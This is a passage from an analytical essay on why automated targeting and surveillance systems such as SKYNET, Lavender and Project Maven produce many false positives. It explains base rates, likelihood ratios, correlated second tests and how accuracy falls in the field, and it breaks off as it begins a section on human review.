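Attacking has the lower expected cost only when the posterior odds exceed C_FP / C_FN. A commander who counts a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed target needs posterior odds of 9 to 1, which in the city requires a likelihood ratio of 90,000. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the ratio only from 90 to 100, so the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

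Precision is an average over everything the system marks. A truck that scores far above the cut-off is more likely to be a launcher than one that barely reaches it, so a force that looks only at the highest-scoring trucks will achieve higher precision than these figures but miss more launchers.

### Fifty-five million phones

SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), is an example of such a search applied to people. Most of what the public knows about it comes from NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide deck that analysts prepared in June 2012 and Edward Snowden later leaked. The analysts were looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had a handful of known couriers' phones. To find others whose owners behaved similarly, they scanned the records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

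They used 80 features of phone metadata, the records of when and where people used each phone and whom it connected to, rather than the content of calls. According to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, a related presentation listed behaviours of interest, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight travel, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that only received calls.

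The analysts tested the method on seven courier phones. They held out each one in turn, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from ordinary phones. They drew 100,000 phones at random to stand for ordinary people and assumed that none belonged to a target. Their first detector averaged the known couriers into one profile and ranked other phones by their similarity to it. When they set it to find half the couriers, it also marked 20 percent of the ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced that to 0.18 percent. The analysts then took more phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, and added them to the training data. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent, while the software still missed half the couriers.

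By ordinary standards that is an excellent classifier, with a likelihood ratio of 50 / 0.008, or 6,250. Calculating its precision also requires the number of couriers, which the slides don't give. The table assumes 1,000 couriers in the first two rows and varies the number in the others.

| Assumed couriers among 55 million phones | False-positive rate | Couriers marked | Others marked | Precision |
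|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.008% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, nine in ten of the phones that the better version marked would belong to people who weren't couriers. With 10,000 couriers, about half would. An agency that doesn't know how many couriers there are can't tell what share of its list is wrong.

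The two error rates are also uncertain because each is based on only a few phones. In a sample of 100,000 phones, a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent is eight phones. The miss rate is based on seven phones, and if a detector finds three or four out of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 90 percent.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test itself. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reports his comments to the technology site Ars Technica. He said there were very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes him calling the methods "ridiculously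 optimistic".

The part of the criticism that begins with "if" goes too far, at least for the couriers, since the slides describe a test in which the software never trained on the phone it was looking for. Holding out one phone in seven is a standard technique when data are scarce. But his complaint about scarcity stands. All seven phones came from the one set the analysts had received, so the test measured how well the software found more phones like those. A courier who worked for a different commander and travelled by different roads might use his phone in a completely different way. The analysts also compared several detectors on the same seven phones and presented the best result, which tends to overstate how well the chosen detector works.

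The NSA analysts had no list of true couriers to check the results against when they ran the classifier on all 55 million phones, so they counted how many of the top scorers the agency was already monitoring. In the version of the slides with the clearest table, they found 21 such phones among the top 500, where a random draw would have given 0.64, and they took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result is good evidence that the scores were far better than chance, but we can't calculate the precision from it, because the other 479 phones may have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers, and some of the 21 weren't couriers either. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's own intelligence service among them, and one person listed only as "Sikh Extremist".

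### The man at the top of the list

The analysts judged that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, vouched for him and said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

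If Zaidan was telling the truth, his score shows how a false positive happens. In 2002 a man with his face half covered handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 somebody left another tape at his office gate. He crossed the country to meet militants and took messages away with him. In phone records this looks much like a courier's work, and more records would only have strengthened the resemblance. Errors like this repeatedly fall on the same kinds of people, including reporters, aid workers, traders and relatives.

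Zaidan already had a number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so the government apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. Nobody has publicly explained why it suspected him.

The slides also don't show that anyone died because of a score. They describe an experiment in finding people to monitor, and neither they nor The Intercept's report ties a score to a particular strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which makes it reasonable to worry about how such scores were used. But Privacy International's headline goes far beyond what the documents support. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the United States chose targets from SKYNET alone, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.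 The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions on the subject.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic had undermined the case for another security program a decade earlier. After a series of spy scandals, US agencies wanted to give lie-detector tests to thousands of employees, and the government asked for a scientific review. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a table for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. The committee thought no real polygraph could be that accurate.

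| How the examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| To avoid accusing loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

At the first setting, investigators have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. At the second, they have only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies have passed and may now be trusted more than before. At the second setting, the test classifies over 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but so would a test that passed everybody.

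The National Research Council committee then calculated how the same test would perform on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of those who failed, between 83 and 98 percent would be guilty, depending on the threshold. For a weaker test, the committee found that a person who failed had an 81 percent chance of being deceptive if half the people tested were, and a 0.4 percent chance if only 1 in 1,000 was. It concluded that the base rate affects the ratio of false to true positives far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold, and that this would apply to any technique of similar accuracy. Better sensors or a better algorithm for reading the charts would therefore have helped less than testing a group in which more people were deceptive.

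Loyal employees who fail a polygraph can lose years of their careers. A commission on FBI security had noted that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved cases, with the officers in effect suspended. Because of this harm, the National Research Council called the choice between false accusations and missed spies unacceptable. It advised that agencies, if they used the test for screening at all, should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee.

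### The quarrel over data mining

By 2006 critics were applying the argument to software. *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, endorsed a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, about the NSA's surveillance of Americans' calls and emails. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a system that identified 40 percent of them, and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. The system would flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people, so only 1.3 percent of those flagged would be terrorists. Raising the detection rate to 70 percent would increase that share to only 2.3 percent. With 90 percent detection and a tenth of the false positives, it would still be only 23 percent. Rudmin noted that this was worse than a coin flip and called the system useless.

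Within an hour, some of Schneier's readers had found a flaw in the last step. Flipping a coin for every American would produce a list on which 1 person in 300,000 was a terrorist, the same as in the population at large. On the list from Rudmin's system, 1 in 76 was, about 4,000 times better. Whether that is useless depends on what the agency does with the names. Several readers pointed out that the FBI could look into 30,000 leads, though another replied that the number might seem acceptable to anyone who wasn't on the list. Mike Hamburg, one of those who thought the FBI could do it, suggested that analysts cut the list to 3,000 by reviewing the data, then collect more data and cut it again to 300 or 400 people, about 50 of them terrorists. He admitted that he had made up the numbers, and under them 950 of the 1,000 terrorists would get away.

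That December, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) made a more careful case against the practice. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They defined data mining as searching data for previously unknown patterns and using them to predict what will happen. Marketers can do this because millions of people shop, but there have been too few terrorist attacks to learn a pattern from. They recommended that agencies get better at following specific suspects. They pointed out that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government already had information about key members of the plot, and that the attackers had many links to one another.

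Kim Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, gave the Senate the fullest reply. He didn't dispute the arithmetic. In his own example, a classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and flags 2,997 of them, along with 299,997 others. But he rejected the assumption that a single program makes one pass over a single database and that everyone it flags then suffers for it. Real systems, he said, start with a group in which terrorists are more common than in the general population, then classify people in several stages. Each stage examines only the people flagged by the previous one, and the later checks are more intrusive and more accurate. If one person turns out to be a terrorist, investigators can follow his contacts to accomplices whom an earlier stage missed.

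He also addressed the shortage of attacks to learn from. Preparations for attacks are more common than attacks themselves, he argued, and software can look separately for identity theft, suspicious money transfers or visits to training camps. He conceded that researchers had shown the multi-stage design to be feasible in models but still had to test it in the real world.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Taipale found a blog post in which Jonas had called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of many existing suspects to pursue first. A later report by the National Research Council made a similar distinction. According to Reason (2009), the committee objected to scanning the general population for frightening patterns, but not to data mining aimed at specific suspects. It concluded, in a passage that Smart Data Collective quotes, that automated identification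 of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

Taipale defended these tools to the senators on the condition that agencies use them only to decide whom to investigate, and that a match never automatically lead to serious consequences for anyone. A precision of 1 percent can be worthwhile when the next step is for an analyst to review a file. Nobody in the debate, including the technology's strongest defender, argued for acting against people on the basis of the first list, and the actions they had in mind were much less severe than a lethal strike.

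### Starting from a tip

These searches have low precision because they screen whole populations, and a force that already has good intelligence doesn't need to do that. Suppose an informant identifies a compound where al-Qaeda's couriers meet. Over a month, 2,000 phones have been near it, and 100 of them belong to couriers. The prior odds that a phone belongs to a courier are now 1 to 19, instead of 1 to 55,000 across all of Pakistan. Even the poorer version of SKYNET, with its false-positive rate still 0.18 percent, would mark 50 couriers and only 3 or 4 other people, a precision of about 94 percent.

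This is a strong reply to the second premise, and it applies to much of ordinary warfare. Vehicles in a column behind the front line are mostly military, and so are the objects beside a runway from which bombers took off that morning. In such places targets aren't rare, and a decent detector will mostly be right.

The 94 percent is too high, though, because the false-positive rate came from phones drawn at random across Pakistan. Most of those belonged to people who live quietly and seldom travel, so they are easy to tell from couriers. More of the people around a couriers' compound will look like couriers, because they include drivers, cousins, shopkeepers who deliver there and perhaps a journalist waiting for an interview. If the software wrongly marks 2 percent of this group, it marks 38 of them along with the 50 couriers, and precision drops to 57 percent. That is still over a hundred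 times the 0.5 percent of the nationwide search. But intelligence that raises the base rate often leaves people who are harder to classify, so a force can't assume that an error rate measured in one population holds in the other.

The NSA's analysts ran into this problem with their first detector. It did tolerably in early experiments but much worse when they tested it against phones seen in Pakistan and not outside the region.

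Searching fewer people also doesn't, by itself, make those flagged more likely to be guilty. A commission under the former FBI director William Webster recommended polygraphs only for staff who could do the greatest damage, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that testing fewer people produces fewer false positives in total, but each person who fails is as likely as before to be innocent. That likelihood falls only if the smaller group contains a larger share of spies, and access to secrets doesn't make someone a spy. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees subject to polygraphs from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Some employees could still be selected at random, which saves money and spares people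 the test but doesn't change the base rate.

Similarly, having a drone search one district instead of ten improves the precision of its detections only if somebody had a good reason to pick that district.

### A second test, and when it helps

The other way to raise precision is to test again. If there are 1,000 couriers, the better version of SKYNET flags 500 of them and 4,400 other people. Suppose the force also has an independent source, such as a network of informants who can report on each person flagged. The informants confirm 80 percent of the real couriers and wrongly confirm 0.8 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 100. That leaves 400 couriers and about 35 other people, raising precision from 10 percent to 92 percent.

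The odds that a flagged person is a courier are 500 to 4,400, or about 0.11 to 1, and multiplying by 100 gives 11 to 1. A third independent source with a likelihood ratio of only 9 would raise the probability to 99 percent. With the worse version's list, which has 99,000 false positives, the same informants would raise it to only about 34 percent. The first test missed 500 of the 1,000 real couriers and the second misses another 100, which leaves the force with 400. For an attack, it may be worth missing more couriers to target fewer of the wrong people.

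Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose that instead of asking informants, the agency buys a second program that analyses the same phone records. In trials on the whole population, the new program marks 50 percent of couriers and 0.5 percent of everyone else, so its likelihood ratio is also 100. But SKYNET wrongly marked the 4,400 people because they travel and telephone like couriers, and the new program analyses the same journeys and calls. It might well also mark 3,960 of them, together with 475 of the 500 couriers.

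| Second test on SKYNET's list | Couriers marked again (of 500) | Others marked again (of 4,400) | Likelihood ratio on this list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informants with independent knowledge | 400 | 35 | 100 | 92% |
| A source that shares some of the same errors | 400 | 880 | 4 | 31% |
| A second program on the same phone records | 475 | 3,960 | 1.06 | 11% |

How much a second test improves precision depends on how much more often it marks targets than non-targets among the cases the first test has already marked. The second program marks 95 percent of those targets and 90 percent of those non-targets, a ratio of 1.06, so precision rises only from 10 to 11 percent. An exact copy of the first program would have a ratio of 1 and add nothing. Yet a commander who hears that two systems have marked a man will probably feel much surer than one who hears that a single system has.

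Any program that works from travel and calls is likely to flag Zaidan. His broadcasts are a different kind of evidence, which a real courier could hardly produce. But such evidence helps only if it affects the decision, and the NSA's slide calls him a member of al-Qaeda even though it also records his employer.

Dependence is often harder to see than in the example of the two programs. An informant may name a man because he has heard that the Americans are asking about that man. If a watch list includes someone because of his phone contacts, a match between the list and a phone-based score counts the same fact twice. When the NSA's analysts were reassured that 21 top scorers were already under surveillance, they were assuming that the agency had picked those 21 for reasons other than their phone use.

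The National Research Council described a similar problem in the reading of polygraph charts. Averaging the verdicts of several examiners who judge a chart separately improves accuracy, because their individual quirks cancel out. Examiners who first see what the others decided agree more often but are probably less accurate. Human review of a proposed target is also a second test, and how much it adds depends on whether the reviewer has evidence besides the software's output.

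The same arithmetic applies to human analysts. Taipale observed that false positives trouble every method of intelligence, and an analyst who picked couriers out of 55 million phone records by eye would produce a worse list than SKYNET's. But no staff of analysts could read that many records. They had to start with a tip, a known associate or a suspicious house, so they mostly investigated people among whom the base rate was already fairly high. Software makes it practical to score every phone in a country or, with systems such as Israel's Lavender, a large part of the population of Gaza. In searches that broad, most of the people flagged are likely to be the wrong ones.

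## What an accuracy figure for a targeting system means

Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, the system that scored much of Gaza's population, said it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Armed forces rarely disclose error rates for software they use in war, and this one bears directly on the premise that error rates in the field are high or unknown. But no one can judge whether 10 percent is high or low without knowing what it is a percentage of.

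### What the officers said and what the army denies

Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, reported the accounts of six unnamed officers for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister outlet Local Call. They told him that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for assassination, whatever his rank. In earlier wars the list of such targets had held a few dozen senior commanders, and analysts had built a case against each man. The officers didn't know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

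The army used Lavender to find them. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and the software looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists signs that might raise a score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At the peak, 37,000 people scored above it.

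About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that it had classified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking into the reasons for each score. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man.

The army disputes most of this. In a statement reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It adds that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

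The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at its own Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or another tool using the same technology. So there is good evidence that Israel had software that scored people by their resemblance to known militants, but the presentation doesn't confirm the other claims. Four of Abraham's officers gave the 37,000 figure, and one gave the 20-second figure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the army opens its systems to them. The army's account of its rules and the officers' account of their practice may also both be correct, since people under pressure skip required checks.

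### Ten percent of what?

Suppose Gaza has 40,000 militants and 500,000 other men, and Lavender marks 37,000 of these 540,000 men. A 10 percent error could then mean four things.

| What the 10 percent measures | People wrongly marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked people who are not militants | 3,700 | 10% |
| Share of militants whom the system misses | 1,000 | 3% |
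| Share of all 540,000 men whom it classifies wrongly, either way | 25,500 | 69% |
| Share of non-militants whom it marks (the false-positive rate) | 50,000 | impossible |

Ten percent cannot be the false-positive rate, because that would mean 50,000 wrongly marked men on a list of only 37,000. It could in principle be the error rate over everyone scored, but then the software would have made 54,000 mistakes, by marking 25,500 men who were not militants and missing 28,500 who were. That would be worse than marking nobody, which would produce 40,000 mistakes and an accuracy of 93 percent.

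The officers' account fits the first row best. The staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked, so they could only learn what share of the marks was right. On that reading, the precision was 90 percent, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked, or 10 percent, were not militants. The false-positive rate would be 3,700 out of 500,000, or 0.7 percent. A spokesman could truthfully cite 0.7 percent and a critic 10 percent for the same list.

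Some readers thought 90 percent was good. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* called it "wildly higher than I would have guessed" and said American forces had probably done worse in Iraq and Afghanistan. It gave no measurements to support this comparison with human targeting, but it rightly raised the question of what the figure should be compared with.

Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, it is an average over the whole list. If Lavender ranked people at all well, fewer than 90 percent of those just above the cut-off were militants, so the cut-off was too low for a commander who requires a 90 percent probability for each attack.

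The size of the sample also matters, though less. If "several hundred" means 300, and 30 of those were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

### Who counts as a militant

According to Abraham, the staff who checked the sample were looking at each person's "affiliation with Hamas". Elsewhere he writes that the 10 percent were not members of its military wing, which is a different test. Hamas also governed Gaza, so its affiliates included police officers and ministry staff. The army's statement defines a lawful target more narrowly, as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. A rescue worker on a Hamas payroll who fits neither description is a civilian.

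The choice of test can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose that 270 of the 300 people in the sample had some affiliation with Hamas, but 40 of those worked for the police, the civil defence service or a ministry and never fought. The staff would report an error rate of 10 percent. Under the army's legal definition, the error rate for the same software would be 70 out of 300, or 23 percent, which is about 8,600 people on the full list.

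One of the officers listed cases he thought had no clear answer, including a man who isn't paid by Hamas but helps it with various things, and a former member. A surveillance system may record who these men call, but somebody has to decide which of them a force is allowed to kill, and the error rate depends on that decision.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when choosing training data, and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Software trained to treat rescue workers' calls as examples of militant behaviour will give high scores to other civilians with similar calling patterns. If the staff who check the results use the same loose definition, they will count many of these civilians as correctly identified.

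Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the Unit 8200 presentation as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a group of people they believe are militants and a much larger group they know nothing about. The software then searches the larger group for people who resemble the suspected militants. No one in the data is a confirmed civilian, so the developers can't simply count false positives. An unknown person who scores 95 may be a militant the army has just discovered or a civilian with a militant's habits, and the developers can't tell which without checking independent evidence.

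Lavender sometimes mistook people for militants because they shared a militant's name and nickname, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Other mistakes happen after the classification. The officer who described the 20-second check said that the most common error arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home. The entry on the list may then be correct even though the strike kills somebody else. Abraham's sources also said that the marked man was sometimes not in the house. If, for illustration, 90 percent of the names are right and 90 percent of the strikes reach the person named, only 81 percent of strikes kill a militant whom the army meant to kill. Neither percentage includes the relatives killed with him, because nobody classified them as targets.

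### A threshold that moved

The officer also said that on days when too few people had high enough scores, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that his superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets. The total rose and fell with the definition of an operative, and 37,000 was its peak. When the definition was broad, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers, and he thought it a shame to waste bombs on them.

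An error rate measured at one setting does not carry over to another. Suppose the sample came from a list of 15,000 people, 10 percent of whom were wrong. The army then lowers the cut-off and adds 22,000 people with weaker scores, 30 percent of whom are wrong. The enlarged list contains 1,500 + 6,600 = 8,100 people who are not militants, or 22 percent of the total, yet an officer could go on quoting 90 percent accuracy in good faith. The figure could also understate accuracy if the staff drew their sample when the definition was at its broadest, because lists from stricter periods would have a lower error rate. Abraham dates the check to about the second week of the war, but nobody can apply its result to a particular strike without knowing the setting at the time.

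On the officers' account, the cut-off also depended on how many targets the air force had left, which has no bearing on how bad it is to kill a civilian. In terms of the threshold formula, the army either assigned a lower cost to wrongful killings whenever the list ran short or did not consider the costs at all. Another source who used the system defended the practice and was at least open about how he weighed a false positive. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack by mistake.

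### Why accuracy falls in the field

Lavender's staff at least checked it on the population where the army used it. Developers of image software more often measure accuracy on pictures held back from the training collection. These pictures come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures, so a program can score well by relying on features that happen to match the right answer there. In one province, a dark shape on pale ground may nearly always be a person, but a program that relies on that pattern will fail in a forest.

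The accuracy of Project Maven's algorithms varied with the setting. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into the first combat trials, they identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, cites models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

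These percentages come from different versions of the software and different tasks, so they don't form a trend. "Accuracy" or "success" could also mean either the share of detections that were right or the share of objects that the software found. The fall from Afghanistan to the Philippines is still informative, because the reviewer describes how models that had worked in Afghanistan performed in the Philippines. A commander in Manila who relied on the Afghan figure would have expected far better results than the software gave there.

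A US Air Force test showed a similar fall. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of the test in December 2021. An experimental program had learned to recognise a surface-to-surface missile from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

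For targeting, the program's false confidence is worse than its low accuracy. A program that was right 25 percent of the time and reported 25 percent confidence would be useless for choosing targets but fairly safe, since no sensible commander would fire on its advice. With error costs of 9 for wrongly attacking and 1 for wrongly holding fire, the threshold for attacking is 90 percent, which the actual program's reported confidence just reaches. A commander who applied the formula correctly would therefore attack. At the real probability of 25 percent, attacking has an expected cost of 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, which is 27 times the expected cost of holding fire (0.25 × 1 = 0.25).

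Simpson's account is a general's summary of one experiment. He blamed the training data and said the Air Force should continue with the technology. The remedy is more pictures from more angles, but according to Defense One, armed forces find these hard to get. A company that makes self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, while armed forces can rarely photograph Chinese and Russian missiles. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones they have. These add new angles and backgrounds, but only those the developers thought to include.

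Enemies also use decoys and disguise to make detectors less accurate. In the earlier depot example, a detector marked 90 of 100 launchers and 9 other vehicles, a precision of 91 percent. If the enemy sets out 50 decoys and the detector marks 40 of them, precision falls to 65 percent. If the enemy also covers the launchers with nets so that the detector finds only 45, it falls to 48 percent. Most strikes on decoys only waste missiles, but disguise is more dangerous for civilians. If a militia moves its launchers in delivery vans, developers who retrain the software to find them are also training it to flag delivery vans.

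Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted in Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Large fixed sites such as air bases fit that description, but good results in finding a base would not show how well the software identifies a vehicle that has left it.

### Newer models

Defenders of AI targeting can fairly object that most of these figures are old. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2021, and the language models now used with it did not exist in usable form when Maven began. A Lawfare reviewer of Manson's book expects that a few more years of progress could make Palantir's largest claims for Maven true.

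Laboratory results give the objection some support. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about military vehicles in radar images, a skill that can take a human analyst months of training and years of practice. After fine-tuning that adjusted only a small part of the model, it identified detailed features of the targets with 98 percent accuracy. If developers can adapt large models with so little retraining, they may be able to repair a failure like the one in the Philippines much faster than before. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, according to Manson's reviewer.

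However, the test images came from a public dataset for target-recognition research, and telling military vehicles apart is easier than finding a launcher in city traffic. A 2 percent error rate does little harm when the task is naming a type of tank, but across 100,000 civilian vehicles it would produce 2,000 false positives.

Models have done less well on broader tests. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on 28 kinds of task using images of the Earth, including recognising, locating and counting objects and comparing scenes over time. The benchmark has 9,295 images and over 44,000 questions and instructions that people verified. The models had weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness, which suggests that high scores on everyday photographs don't carry over to pictures from above. The benchmark tests general competence on civilian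 and scientific imagery, so it doesn't give an error rate for any military system, and developers have released stronger models since the paper came out in March 2026.

Language models also write plans, where mistakes are harder to count. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, staff officers and AI tools devised ways to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The officers produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense. Measuring the quality of the plans is harder than timing them, because someone who knows the aircraft and weapons has to check each one, which takes much longer than the software took to write them.

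A faster system can also make more errors in total even if its error rate falls. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and about 5,000 afterwards. Suppose 10 percent of the original 1,000 were wrong and the new models halved the error rate. The number of wrong targets would still rise from 100 to 250 a day. Processing a target is several steps short of attacking it, so these errors would not all lead to wrongful strikes, but somebody would need to notice each one.

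In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute point out that safety engineers assess a particular system, for a particular use, in a defined environment. Aviation authorities, for example, certify one type of aircraft against the requirements for that type, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore think that the usual evidence of progress, such as a language model's scores on puzzles or general knowledge, can't show that the model is fit to help select targets. The researchers want elected governments to set a tolerance for failure beforehand and developers to meet it, and they object to AI companies choosing both the tests and the pass mark.

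Safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for protective systems, illustrate such tolerances. At the weakest level, a system may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the strictest, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times. Lavender's reported 10 percent would be at the upper limit of the weakest level. The comparison is loose, because the scale measures how often a protective device fails when needed, while Lavender's figure is the share of wrong names on a list, but it gives an idea of how far the standards of the two fields differ.

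Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a reason to test the software for failures specific to it, but a weaker reason to ignore how people would perform in its place, since a commander who doesn't use the software still has to choose targets.

### What outsiders can find out

The public record on military AI consists mostly of contracts, speeches, leaks and accounts of individual strikes. Even basic facts about the software can be uncertain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) includes a table of American programmes that appear to use language models for decision support. This use is explicit for the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, but marked as inferred for a December 2024 extension of Palantir's work on an Army platform. Jon Bateman of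 the Carnegie Endowment, introducing an interview with Manson, said that the US government won't tell the public how these systems work or whether they work at all.

Reports of particular strikes can prove that a system or its users made a mistake, but they can't establish an error rate. Journalists go to places where something seems to have gone wrong. If they investigate 20 strikes and find that 15 hit civilians, the rate across all strikes may be far below 75 percent, because they didn't investigate the strikes that hit missile depots. Many wrongful strikes may also go unnoticed, so the total number of errors can be higher than the known cases suggest.

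A proper estimate needs a random sample of strikes, and investigators who can establish what was at each site without relying on the intelligence that led to the attack. The sample size needed depends on the error rate being claimed. If 300 randomly chosen strikes contain no errors, a force can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent. To claim a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 strikes without an error. The United States reported more than 13,000 targets in Iran, which is enough for a sample of that size. Access is the obstacle during a war because investigators can seldom visit buildings bombed on the other side, but satellite images, residents' testimony and later visits can settle many cases.

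The United States has reduced its capacity for such work. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 percent. It also reports that he cut the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, from ten people to one. One person can't investigate 300 strikes in any useful time.

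None of this proves that the classified error rates are bad. An armed force may have excellent test results and keep them secret to avoid showing an enemy which disguises work. The error-cost argument requires that commanders themselves don't know how often Maven is wrong in the field. If only the public doesn't know, that is a problem for democratic control, but a commander with a recent, independent measurement for his own area and threshold could still decide rationally whether to use the software.

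The available evidence suggests that commanders often lack such a measurement. If the officers Abraham interviewed are right, the Israeli army relied on a single percentage from the early weeks while the threshold, the definition of a militant and the population around them all changed. Manson's examples suggest that American users learned of some failures only after they had taken the software to a new country. This evidence is thin and comes largely from critics and unnamed insiders. The armed forces could refute it by letting qualified outsiders examine their tests. The Israeli army has instead answered doubts about accuracy by saying that an analyst independently checks each target.

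## How human review is supposed to catch automated errors

If an analyst independently checks every target, as the Israeli army says happens, a force can tolerate a fairly inaccurate system, because the analyst will reject most of its mistakes. Critics of decision-support systems answer that reviewers let too many mistakes through. The two sides disagree about the catch rate, the share of wrongly proposed targets that human review rejects.

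### What review does to the numbers

If a force attacks every target that its reviewers approve, then

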